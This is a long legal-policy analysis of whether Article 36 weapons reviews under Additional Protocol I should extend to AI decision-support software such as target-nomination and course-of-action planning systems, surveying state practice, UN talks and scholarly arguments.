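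CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, part of a legal toolkit from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says that because states may not use illegal weapons, every state must arguably check whether its weapons are legal. This explains why a prudent state would conduct reviews, but a ban on a result does not always create a duty to follow a procedure. For example, a state that never reviewed its weapons, and by luck bought only lawful ones, would not have broken the ban.

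The Geneva Conventions provide a firmer basis. Their common Article 1 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law, and the ICRC wrote in 2019 that the requirement to review new weapons also follows from it. Buchan agrees that a state must check weapons, means and methods before it fields them, but does not accept that this duty is the same as the one in Article 36. Article 36 applies as soon as a state begins to study an item and requires a check against all international law that binds the state. The duty to ensure respect covers only IHL, and a state could meet it with a single check just before fielding the item.

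Common Article 1 does not contain the words "weapon, means or method", so a lawyer could use it to demand a check of the target nominator without first classifying the software. The lawyer could address that demand to the United States and Israel, which are both parties to the Geneva Conventions. Buchan does not take the argument this far. This argument would be less useful for reviewing the course-of-action planner. If the planner recommended a cross-border strike that complied with IHL but breached the UN Charter, a check against IHL alone would miss the breach.

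### How few states are known to conduct reviews

The count of fewer than 20 countries that Buchan cites dates from July 2019 and comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank. No newer count seems to exist. The count is worldwide and includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, so it covers at most 17 parties, or about one in ten.

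Other evidence suggests that a similarly small number of states conduct reviews. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states with a review procedure, and in 2015 Vincent Boulanin wrote for SIPRI that the "vast majority" had none. The UK Ministry of Defence described a 2015 forum on weapons reviews in which fourteen states were the main participants. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from eight states attended a meeting in Sydney in April 2024. Attendance is only a rough guide, since a state may attend to learn how to start conducting reviews, or may conduct reviews and not attend.

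The 2019 figure depends on what states disclose as well as on whether they comply. It leaves out any state that reviews its weapons without telling anyone, and it may include some whose committees do little reviewing. Still, 150 states are unlikely to have working procedures that no researcher, ally or supplier has ever mentioned.

Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, notes that no international mechanism checks whether states comply with the duty, and that no agreed international standard tells them how to conduct a review. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that some states wanted the Protocol to create a special international body to assess new weapons. The idea did not win wide support, and the treaty left each state to assess its own weapons.

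### Australia's two sets of rules

Australia has published more about its legal reviews than most states. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction* (2020), released in part under freedom-of-information law, required staff to consult the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in the study, development or purchase of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The lawyers had to complete a review before the item entered service. The instruction was due to run until July 2023.

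In 2024 the Australian Defence Force revised its guide for reviewers. Colonel Damian Copeland, the force's director of operations and international law, described the new version in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems). The first part of the guide defines terms and sets out responsibilities, and the second explains the traditional review. The third adds a "functional review" for new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. The force planned to try out the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months.

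The functional review fills a gap in the older method. In a traditional review, as Copeland describes it, the reviewer asks whether any rule bans the weapon and whether its effects are inherently unlawful, and normally leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander who uses it. Buchan describes a broader review, in which the reviewer also asks whether troops could obey those rules with the weapon. The narrower review makes some sense for a rifle, because the person firing it chooses the target, but an autonomous weapon's software selects targets itself, so somebody has to check whether it does so lawfully.

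In a functional review, the reviewer first identifies which of the software's functions the targeting rules govern and what standard each must meet. The reviewer then collects performance data and tests each function in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. The tests may show that the software performs a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. The reviewer also determines how much human control the system needs and who is responsible for it.

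This procedure does not require the software to fire anything. The target nominator also performs a function that the law of targeting governs, and a reviewer could test it in the same way. But Copeland writes about autonomous weapons throughout and does not say whether the third part of the guide extends to software that only advises.

Australia's general AI rules cover decision-support software. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) apply to all AI that the department or the armed forces use, and their definition of AI includes systems that generate recommendations. The uses under consideration include logistics and tools to "improve the quality and timeliness of strategic, operational and tactical decision making". Every use must comply with Australian and international law. A named official must be accountable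 for each system at each stage of its life, and staff must be able to trace how its outputs relate to its inputs.

Article 36 appears in these rules only under the heading "AI in weapon systems". Staff who put AI into a weapon system must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when it needs a review. Staff who buy the course-of-action planner have no such specific instruction, though they must consider any legal obligations that apply. The same passage repeats that Australia must review all new "weapons, means and methods of warfare", so an official who considered the planner a means of warfare would still have to send it for review.

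The government has already accepted that software can fall under the article. In a statement on international law reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, it says that a cyber capability could "in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method. This does not settle whether the article covers software that only gives advice, since many cyber capabilities, unlike advice, act directly on an enemy's machines.

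### Europe, the United States and Israel

The European definitions mostly predate the present generation of AI. Norway's is the clearest, since it requires assessment of systems that support operative planning, whether or not they use AI. Germany's definitions of means and methods don't mention specific technologies but are broad enough to cover some advisory software. Both come from SIPRI's 2017 compendium, which records how officials described their rules but has little information on how often states applied them to planning software.

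The joint Dutch and Swiss paper of 2017 left open what counts as a means of warfare apart from weapons. Denmark's 2016 military manual, as quoted by Buchan, requires reviewers to examine "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems". A delivery system carries a weapon to its target, as an aircraft carries a bomb. None of the three terms fits a program that ranks plans. But Denmark is a party to the Protocol, and a national manual cannot reduce what the treaty requires.

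The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that reviews assure commanders, politicians, the public and allies "that UK weapons are lawful". Britain reportedly reviews military doctrine too, which would make it easier to treat a standing practice of planning with AI as a method of warfare. The ministry has since issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Checks under such a directive could examine much the same things as an Article 36 review, but they would show how Britain interprets the treaty only if the ministry said the treaty required them.

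The American review policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so it excludes advisory software unless the software is part of one. In a statement that CCDCOE quotes, the US government describes at least two stages of review. The first determines whether the law of war prohibits a new weapon outright, and the second examines whether each particular operation complies with that law.

A strike based on the target nominator's list would therefore receive legal scrutiny at the second stage even if nobody had reviewed the nominator. But a lawyer reviewing one strike sees only the evidence for that target. If the software mistakes schools for barracks in 4 per cent of cases, the lawyer is unlikely to discover this and may rely on the same faulty evidence as everyone else.

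American policy is changing, most clearly on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*. That summer, the House and Senate texts of the annual defence bill included a requirement that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. An officer who chooses among the planner's options already has that responsibility formally.

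Other bills could reach further. Just Security describes proposals that would require more human judgement where the risk to life is greater, set testing standards, or prohibit some military uses of AI. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also reports moves in the Senate to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI in its operations, and finds that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. A general testing standard could apply to the target nominator and the planner, but it would do so as domestic law and would not show what Congress or the Pentagon thinks Article 36 requires of the states that joined the Protocol.

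Israel's 2016 statement refers to "new weapons" but does not define the term in a way that would settle whether Gospel or Lavender counts as one. No government, including Israel's, appears to have published a review of an advisory system.

| State | Party to the Protocol | Published scope of review | Does it cover advisory software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | New or materially modified weapons, means and methods | Unclear; the AI policy covers it but mentions Article 36 only for weapon systems |
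| United Kingdom | Yes | Weapons, means and methods, reportedly including doctrine | Unclear; perhaps if doctrine prescribes its use |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | Yes | Weapon systems, means, and structural uses of either | Left open in 2017 |
| Germany | Yes | Weapons, objects that directly influence military capabilities, and plans, concepts or doctrine | Not by name, but possibly |
| Denmark | Yes | Weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems | Not on the list |
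| Norway | Yes | Includes systems that support operative planning | Yes for planning systems, though perhaps with less than a full review |
| United States | No | Weapons and weapon systems, as a matter of policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Israel | No | New weapons | Unclear |

### Joint statements on military AI

States have linked legal reviews to AI more readily in joint declarations than in their own rules. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy gives legal reviews as an example of the steps states should take to ensure that their military AI is used lawfully. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also refers to such reviews. Goussac and Liivoja cite both documents as signs of how central reviews have become to states' thinking about military AI.

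Both documents deal with military AI as a whole, so they associate legal reviews with many systems besides weapons. But neither is binding, and a state can endorse them while denying that the law requires any review of advisory software. Goussac and Liivoja observe that some military uses of AI do not fit neatly into the categories that states now review. Their example is an AI-enabled reconnaissance vessel that does no physical harm.

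Australia implements the Political Declaration and the Blueprint without settling the legal question. Its policy requires accountability, reliability and testing for all military AI, but its specific instructions on Article 36 apply only to AI in weapon systems.

The United Nations has focused mostly on autonomous weapons, on which the General Assembly has passed annual resolutions since 2023. In December 2024, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In its April 2025 reply, the ICRC argued for reviews of decision-support systems, but its opinion does not count as state practice.

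The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The GGE on LAWS, the expert group responsible for them, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

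The target nominator does not meet this description because an analyst vets each entry and an officer authorises each strike. The planner and the supply forecaster are even further from meeting it. The draft would cover advisory software only as a component of a system that could complete the whole sequence by itself.

The draft's call for states to conduct legal reviews takes its wording almost directly from Article 36, but replaces "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" with "LAWS". Its call for states to guard against automation bias also covers only autonomous weapons. Under the paragraph on reviews, states "should" conduct them "in addition to their legal obligations", so a government that has not joined the Protocol could accept the paragraph without admitting any legal duty.

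On 4 September 2026, the group adopted the report of its three-year discussions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November, the convention's parties decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

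The reported decision covers autonomous weapons but not advisory systems. The group's mandate was to discuss autonomous weapons, so the omission does not imply agreement that advisory systems need no review. Just Security names REAIM, a less formal process led by the Netherlands and South Korea, as a forum that does address target generation and decision support.

### What secrecy prevents lawyers from proving

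Later practice helps to interpret a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree. If a party bought a course-of-action planner in 2025 and published nothing about a review, an outsider cannot tell why. The party may have reviewed the planner and classified the result, it may never review anything, or it may have concluded that Article 36 did not apply. Only the last would be evidence that the state reads the article narrowly.

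Widespread non-compliance is another reason the absence of published reviews of planning software cannot show that Article 36 excludes it. About nine in ten parties have no publicly known procedure for reviewing even ordinary weapons such as artillery, yet nobody concludes from this that the article does not cover them.

Evidence that a state checked its software would not by itself show that the state believed Article 36 required the check. The Pentagon could test the target nominator thoroughly because its own policy required it, and Australia could do the same under its AI rules. A review counts towards the treaty's meaning only if the state conducting it is a party to the treaty and regards the review as part of its treaty duty.

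The published definitions are better evidence, because governments chose the words and other governments can read them. They show that states disagree about advisory software. Norway's rule is evidence against any agreement among the parties to exclude all such software, and the Danish list and the Dutch and Swiss paper are evidence against one to include it. But these definitions come from a small and probably unrepresentative group of states, since a state with no review procedure has little reason to publish a definition.

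Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the quality of the reviews that do take place. Buchan notes that it can make reviews uneven in rigour and raise doubts about whether states conduct them at all. A government has good reasons to hide a weapon's failure rate from an enemy, but not to hide which categories of equipment it reviews. In 2020 France proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts did some of this in Geneva in March 2025, when they presented their national practice on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled capabilities.

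Such exchanges could eventually supply the missing evidence. If a dozen parties stated that they review target-nomination software because Article 36 requires it, and no other party objected, an interpreter would have a reason to read "means of warfare" as including such software. The governments could make these statements without naming the software or releasing test results.

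## The arguments for and against extending the duty

Neither the wording of Article 36 nor the practice of states settles whether advisory software needs a review, so lawyers also argue about whether it ought to have one. The main argument for extending the duty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 36 exists to stop unlawful means of fighting before anyone uses them.
2. Advice can shape an attack as much as a weapon does.
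3. No other check examines the advice before use.
4. States should therefore review advisory systems under Article 36.

Several authors make parts of this argument, though none sets it out in exactly these steps. Only the first premise is about Article 36. The second and third support some legal check before use, but a defence ministry could accept both and run that check under its own policy rather than Article 36.

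### What the purpose of Article 36 can justify

Few lawyers dispute the first premise, and Buchan describes the article's role as "gatekeeping". They disagree about how much follows from it. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter uses a treaty's purpose to understand its words, not to add duties that the words leave out. Interpreters can also easily state a purpose too broadly. Article 36 has little to do with target lists if it exists to keep illegal weapons out of arsenals. If it exists to prevent illegal attacks, states ought to review their officer training too, because badly trained commanders can also cause them. The governments that negotiated the Protocol limited how far they would pursue the broader aim, since few of them wanted an international body to assess new weapons.

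The reply is that "means of warfare" in Article 36 is already wide enough to include planning software, so nobody has to go beyond the text. Interpreters use the purpose only to choose between two possible readings. The drafting history gives this some support. In Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja recall that government experts meeting before the negotiations expected an automated battlefield on which "the soldier plays an increasingly less important role". Software that nominates targets does reduce soldiers' role in finding them. But the remark shows only that the experts foresaw automation, and they may have been thinking of machines that fire weapons.

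The word "employment" poses more difficulty for extending the duty. A reviewer must determine whether employing an item would break the law. Using a blinding laser against soldiers' eyes is itself illegal, but using software that nominates targets only means reading a list, which no rule forbids. Supporters of extension can answer that the article also covers items whose employment would be unlawful in only "some" circumstances. A force that bombed every building on the list without checking any of them would breach the duty to take precautions, and reviewers could treat that practice as the employment of the software. This is a fair reading, but it makes the legal argument depend on what people do with the software's advice.

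### Whether advice matters when a human decides

The usual objection to the second premise is that a person makes every decision to attack, so the software breaks no rule. Blanchard and Bruun accept the factual part of this objection, writing that support systems inform legal assessments but do not carry them out. Israel's military defends its targeting software on similar grounds. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser in Israel's Ministry of Justice, reports in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) that the military's experts check the facts about a proposed target and whether an attack would be appropriate under international law.

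The objection that a decision-support system breaks no rule until a person acts on its output would also exempt rifles, which break no rule until somebody fires them. A better version of the objection is based on the order of events. A soldier decides whom to shoot before the rifle fires, whereas a system that nominates targets produces its list before a person decides, so somebody whose job is to catch errors in the list can still do so.

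Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute that such people can be relied on. They criticise the "perceived benignity" of support systems, the assumption that these tools assist human decisions without influencing them. They conclude from a case study of Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

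Dorsey and Bo, writing with Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz in a 2025 submission to the UN (available from the Asser Institute), explain how this could happen. Armed forces tolerate errors in the software's output because they expect human reviewers to catch them. But the software also speeds up the work and determines what the reviewers see, which makes their review worse. Dorsey, Bo and their colleagues call human control over these systems "frequently superficial", and list among the causes automation bias, anchoring (the pull of the first answer a person sees) and a bias towards acting over waiting. Their evidence on real operations comes largely from press reports, and it would take experiments on human checking to show how often officers catch a bad recommendation.

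The pace of recent operations makes the worry more concrete. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, of which Grok, a language model made by xAI, had generated 2,000. That is about 52 targets an hour. If an analyst spent twenty minutes on each, 18 analysts on duty at all times could keep up. The Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would require more than 330 analysts on duty. A large force could find them, but it would lose much of the saving in staff that makes the software attractive.

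Woodcock and Dorsey's main example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The press has reported that AI systems played a part, but the Pentagon had not officially commented by mid-July. Woodcock and Dorsey blame an outdated target database and do not claim that software mistook the school for a military site. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst has said that the agency's rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, and that many records went unchecked for longer. Woodcock and Dorsey think AI turned old records into strikes faster and left people fewer chances to notice the mistake.

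This is weak evidence for the second premise, because officers using paper files and the same database might have bombed the same school. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the software contributed.

The argument also does not need so strong a premise. Intelligence officers and political advisers have always shaped attacks, and no treaty requires states to review them. Software differs from these advisers because a state can test it before a war starts and because a single fault recurs in every headquarters that runs it. A biased model would therefore mislead many staffs rather than one, in a pattern that a tester could find. These differences are a good reason to review advisory software even if advice usually matters less than weapons do.

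### Other checks on the advice

The third premise is false if something else already does the job. There are four candidates.

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but an adviser who vets single strikes will not learn the software's error rate. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, however, records a majority view, according to Buchan, that advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. The manual covers cyber operations, for which specialists often build a tool to attack one particular network. A lawyer can assess such a tool together with the operation. The target nominator may be used for years and list thousands of targets, so a lawyer who approved its use in one operation would have learned little about its use in the next.

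Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. This duty covers every strike, whether or not anyone has reviewed the software. But it applies too late to stop a state from buying a bad system, and verification works only if the analyst has an independent source. If the nominator lists a school as a barracks because of an outdated database entry, an analyst who checks the same database will repeat the error. Articles of War's *Deciding with AI Systems* cites Article 57 as one of the few provisions that clearly imply a human who is responsible for compliance. Article 57 does not ensure that this human gets enough time or information, whereas a reviewer could insist on both before the software entered service.

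Armed forces also test their software and have policies on AI. These could in principle cover everything that an Article 36 review would, but at least one such policy has a large gap. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, examined JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI. Its section on legal and ethical considerations has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and its passages on assurance (showing that a system meets its requirements) do not mention law. Engineers could therefore certify that the target nominator is right 95 per cent of the time without anyone asking whether that is good enough for the rule of distinction. Sari and Evans add that companies have no duty of their own to make products that comply with the law of armed conflict. The ministry might discover a legal problem only after the system is finished, and would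 then have to pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law.

The last possible substitute is export control, under which a company may need its government's approval to sell military software abroad. Mimran considers it a poor substitute because the government is sometimes both regulator and customer, few states belong to the export regimes, and software crosses borders more easily than missiles do. Export control also doesn't cover software that a state builds for its own use.

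On present evidence, the third premise is roughly right, because none of these checks requires anyone to find out, before purchase, how often the software would lead a reasonably careful staff into an unlawful attack. But the ministry could close the gap in JSP 936 by adding a legal assessment to the directive, and the premise would then no longer hold for Britain.

### Maps, spreadsheets and staff manuals

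Even someone who accepts all three premises may object that the conclusion seems to cover too much, including the map that shows an artillery officer where the town is, the radio that carries the order to fire, the spreadsheet that adds up the shells, and the staff manual that recommends how to plan the battle. AI makes the problem larger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that decision-support tools could help with nearly any problem in which people must interpret large amounts of varied data and then act, and that describes most of the work of a headquarters. The objection also has legal force, because under the Vienna Convention a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result counts against a reading.

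Maps and radios clearly fall outside both McClelland's test and Klonowska's criteria because they display or carry information without interpreting it.

Sari and Evans suggest a different dividing line, based on what the law regulates. In their view, software that plans supply chains or maintenance schedules is unlikely to engage any rule of the law of armed conflict, while software that collects prisoners' personal data, writes intelligence reports or nominates targets almost certainly will. By this standard, some spreadsheets should be reviewed. One that estimates how many civilians a bomb will kill supplies half of the comparison that proportionality requires, and a wrong formula would mislead every officer who used it. A staff manual that told officers to count every man near a target as a fighter should be reviewed for the same reason, and it would not be absurd to have a lawyer read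 either one.

The remaining part of the objection concerns workload. Sari and Evans concede that it may not be obvious at first which rules a system engages, so someone has to look at each tool, at least briefly. A short questionnaire would probably be enough for most. The supply forecaster would need no further review unless officers used its forecasts to choose which shells to fire. The course-of-action planner would need further review because it may recommend a strike across a border.

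### Few reviewers, and what an approval is worth

Fewer than twenty states are publicly known to review even their weapons. Reviewing software would require skills that many of their lawyers lack. Buchan quotes a SIPRI report that calls for reviewers with "a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience". The American armed forces have large legal staffs, but according to Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, adapting weapons as quickly as soldiers do in Ukraine strains current US review policy. Much of the information reviewers need also belongs to companies. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical experts among the things that may keep it from them.

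A state that lacks the capacity to review software is not excused from a legal duty to do so. Lack of capacity is also a poor reason to field the software unreviewed, because a state that cannot measure how often the software nominates the wrong targets will also struggle to verify targets. The state has some leverage over suppliers before it signs the contract. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, propose that governments require suppliers to demonstrate compliance as a condition of purchase.

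The more serious drawback is that reviewers could have less time for weapons. Suppose a ministry can complete twenty reviews a year, and its armed forces adopt fifteen weapons and forty software tools in that time. Either most of the tools go unreviewed, or the reviewers spend less time on each item, including the weapons. The sensible course would be to send only a few tools for full review, but ministries short of staff may instead approve all forty after a brief check.

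A hasty approval could be worse than none if it makes people trust the software more. Even a careful approval may offer less assurance than it seems to. Assaad and Dorsey, critics of AI targeting, write that Lavender and Gospel "could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria" of an Article 36 review. They see the problem less in the systems' design than in how forces use them, at a speed and on a scale that make the rules on attack harder to follow. A system's use can also change after approval. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later experimented with it and used it for targeting, which an approval of the video tool would not have covered.

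Supporters can reply that a review that passed Lavender in this way would be a bad one. Reviewers must judge an item by its normal or expected use, and for a system that nominates targets, that includes how many names it lists in a day and how long analysts get for each. If analysts get only a few seconds, the reviewer can refuse approval or set a minimum time. This is a good legal reply, but it assumes that the armed force tells the reviewer the truth about its plans and later keeps to the conditions. In wartime, commanders will be under pressure to drop a condition that slows them down, and because reviews are usually secret, no outsider would know if they did.

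It is not known whether officers check a system's output less carefully once lawyers have approved the system. If they do, reviewers could reduce the effect by approving only specific uses and stating the system's error rate in the approval.

### The case for leaving advisory software out

Hardly anyone seems to argue in print that states should leave all advisory software unreviewed. American policy comes closest in practice, since it covers only weapons and weapon systems. A government lawyer could still make a respectable case for that position.

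The argument against extending the duty would start with an older reading of the treaty. Klonowska reports that lawyers commonly took "means" to refer to a weapon's design and "methods" to how a force was expected to use it. On that reading, the whole treaty article concerns weapons, as its heading suggests, and doesn't cover a program that ranks plans. Opponents could add that excluding such programs wouldn't permit anyone to attack civilians, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. The law puts responsibility on the people who plan and order attacks, and a review would let a commander whose strike goes wrong blame the committee that approved the software years earlier.

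Reviews also take time, and civilians may die during the delay if the software would have protected them, for example by spotting a school that human analysts had missed. Some critics of military AI concede that it could protect civilians. Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if states constrain it properly. Mimran, who thinks Gospel should be reviewed as a means of warfare, accepts that such reviews may find AI to be a powerful aid to compliance because it helps commanders take in more sources of information quickly.

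The narrow reading of the treaty is defensible, although it means that the word "means" adds little to "weapon". The argument about blame is weaker, because states have long reviewed missiles without relieving commanders of responsibility for where they land. The argument about delay assumes that a system protects civilians, which nobody can know until it has been tested and which a review could help to establish. At most, it is a reason to review quickly. Together, these arguments support a narrow reading of the 1977 text better than they support fielding a target-nomination system that no lawyer has examined.

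### Reviews without a ruling on "means" and "methods"

Some authors argue that lawyers should review decision-support software without first settling what the treaty's terms mean. They build on the functional review that Copeland described for autonomous weapons in *A Functional Approach* (Articles of War, 2024). But Copeland kept the traditional first step of checking whether the item meets the state's definition of a weapon, means or method of warfare.

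Goussac and Liivoja, in their 2025 article for Articles of War, use Copeland's idea to decide whether to hold a review. A state would ask what a piece of military AI does and, if international law regulates that function in any way, assess whether the software can perform it lawfully. They warn that "an overly narrow or legalistic approach" to this decision may make reviews less useful. They would still use the language of Article 36 as a guide when a state conducts its review for some other reason.

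The functional approach settles the planner's case, which the definitions could not. The planner needs a review because it recommends strikes across borders, which international law regulates. The target nominator also needs one, but the forecaster mostly does not. However, "in any way" is very broad. The Third Geneva Convention regulates how much food prisoners of war receive, so a program that plans meals for a prisoner-of-war camp would also need a review. A legal check of that program might be sensible, but no one would call the program a means of warfare. The functional approach works well as a policy for deciding what lawyers should look at, but less well as an interpretation of Article 36.

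In a 2026 article, Goussac and Liivoja offer a possible legal basis for such a policy. They argue that common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. A state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken such a step. They consider this a more natural basis than Article 36 for reviewing software that is hard to classify as a weapon, means or method. But the "reasonable steps" standard leaves each state to decide what is reasonable. A government could reply that its legal advisers and testing programme are sufficient, which would reopen the question of whether they can substitute for a review.

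A state could also require reviews by policy alone, as the United States does for weapons and as the ICRC suggests for some decision-support systems. It could then choose its own threshold and exempt the prison kitchen without having to define "means". However, a minister can waive a policy, and other states would have no legal ground to complain. This drawback matters less because states comply so poorly with the treaty, and a policy that a ministry follows would be more useful for the target nominator than a treaty duty it ignores.

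Another option is for military lawyers to review a tool while the staff plans the operation. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano explain in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that experts have proposed these "operational legal reviews" for cyber operations, partly because nobody could agree on what counts as a cyber weapon. Germany reviews cyber means in this way and combines the review with its duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano think the model could be useful for AI.

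An operational review would suit the planner in one respect, because a lawyer on the staff could see which border the recommended strike would cross. But that lawyer would have hours rather than months, and only existing test data. The review could apply conditions set by an earlier, fuller review, but could hardly replace it.

### New rules instead of reviews

Some critics object that reviews only apply the law as it stands. Goussac and Liivoja themselves call reviews "essential but insufficient" for this reason. A national review cannot settle how much human involvement the law ought to require, or which uses of AI states should ban. Two governments could review the same AI system that nominates targets in good faith and reach opposite results because they disagree about how much checking the rule on precautions requires.

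The campaign group Article 36 wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on new rules. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) proposes that these rules prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The group also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. It wants states to be able to trace how a system reached its output, and to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. Guyot and Moyes reject the argument that AI may spare civilians. They say the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

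A halt would protect civilians from the target nominator's errors more reliably than a review could, but it would also give up whatever the software does well. The group's reply to this objection relies on a few recent wars, in which outsiders cannot separate the software's effects from those of the orders. The proposed ban would also be hard to apply. If an analyst spends five minutes on an entry and finds nothing wrong with it, it is unclear whether the list or the analyst's judgement was the primary basis for the attack. Because the proposal concerns systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, it would not cover a planning system that recommended a campaign without naming targets.

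The ICRC (2026) also wants new binding rules, but for autonomous weapons, whose users cannot know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike. An officer who receives a target list knows what the targets are, at least if the list is accurate. This difference may explain why the ICRC has asked for reviews of decision-support systems but not for a treaty on them.

States have no obvious place to negotiate rules on advisory software. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would bring in a decade of expertise, but the talks might then have to cover either a small share of these systems or far too many. They could start a separate process, which would take more time and risk producing contradictory rules. Or they could discuss military AI in general, though the results would probably include little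 specific to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process, but do not choose among the three options.

New rules would not settle the dispute over Article 36. If a new treaty banned relying mainly on AI to choose targets, reviewers would have to apply that ban too. But a government that does not regard a system that nominates targets as a means or method of warfare would still see no duty to submit it for review, unless the treaty included its own review duty.

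## Which rules a state could break by following the advice

When a state reviews an AI decision-support system, the reviewer has to ask whether the system's "employment" would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A target list or ranked plan breaks few rules by itself, so most of the possible breaches lie in what a military staff does with it.

### What the reviewer judges

Article 36 requires a legal review, so a planning system can pass even if it is slow and overpriced. According to Buchan, the article does not require a technical review of efficiency, an ethical review, a policy review of when to use the item, or an economic review of costs and benefits.

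One possible exception is the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties. It protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Under the ICRC guide, reviewers should consider the clause when no other rule applies. But Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only to interpret other rules. On that view, a reviewer could not reject the target nominator just because the public finds machine-made lists of people repugnant.

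The ICRC also says that a reviewer cannot assess a means of warfare without considering how a force will use it. For advisory software, the reviewer has to study the staff who use it as well as the program, including what other sources analysts can consult and what doctrine tells them to do with the top recommendation. If analysts can be expected to approve entries on a target list without reading them, that is arguably the expected use, even if the manual forbids it. By contrast, an officer who adds a personal enemy to the list is misusing the system, and the reviewer need not plan for that.

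Reviewers would rarely find advice unlawful in all circumstances, since even a system that nominates targets poorly could supply leads for analysts to investigate from scratch. They would more often set conditions. Buchan suggests limiting an AI system to defensive purposes or to stable and predictable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout. A reviewer would have reason to refuse approval if the force could not meet any adequate condition, for instance because it has too few analysts.

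### Distinction: when a wrong identification becomes a breach

A civilian can end up on a target list in several ways. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the targeting process into stages. The force first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, then chooses a method and a set of features for recognising members of that class. The software and an analyst then sort individuals, and finally somebody has to find them.

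People normally make the first decision, and states disagree about it. A writer for the ICRC (2019) notes that states accept the general ban on indiscriminate attacks but dispute parts of it, such as when civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. If a force defines its class of targets too broadly, software that works perfectly will still list civilians as targets.

The choice of features causes a different problem. A force may attack a fighter because of that person's status or conduct, but software often detects only signs that tend to go with either. Lavender reportedly used signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. A displaced civilian might do all three. Anna Rosalie Greipl writes in Articles of War that software used to detect threats from how people move could flag a civilian with a disability whose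 gait was missing from its training data.

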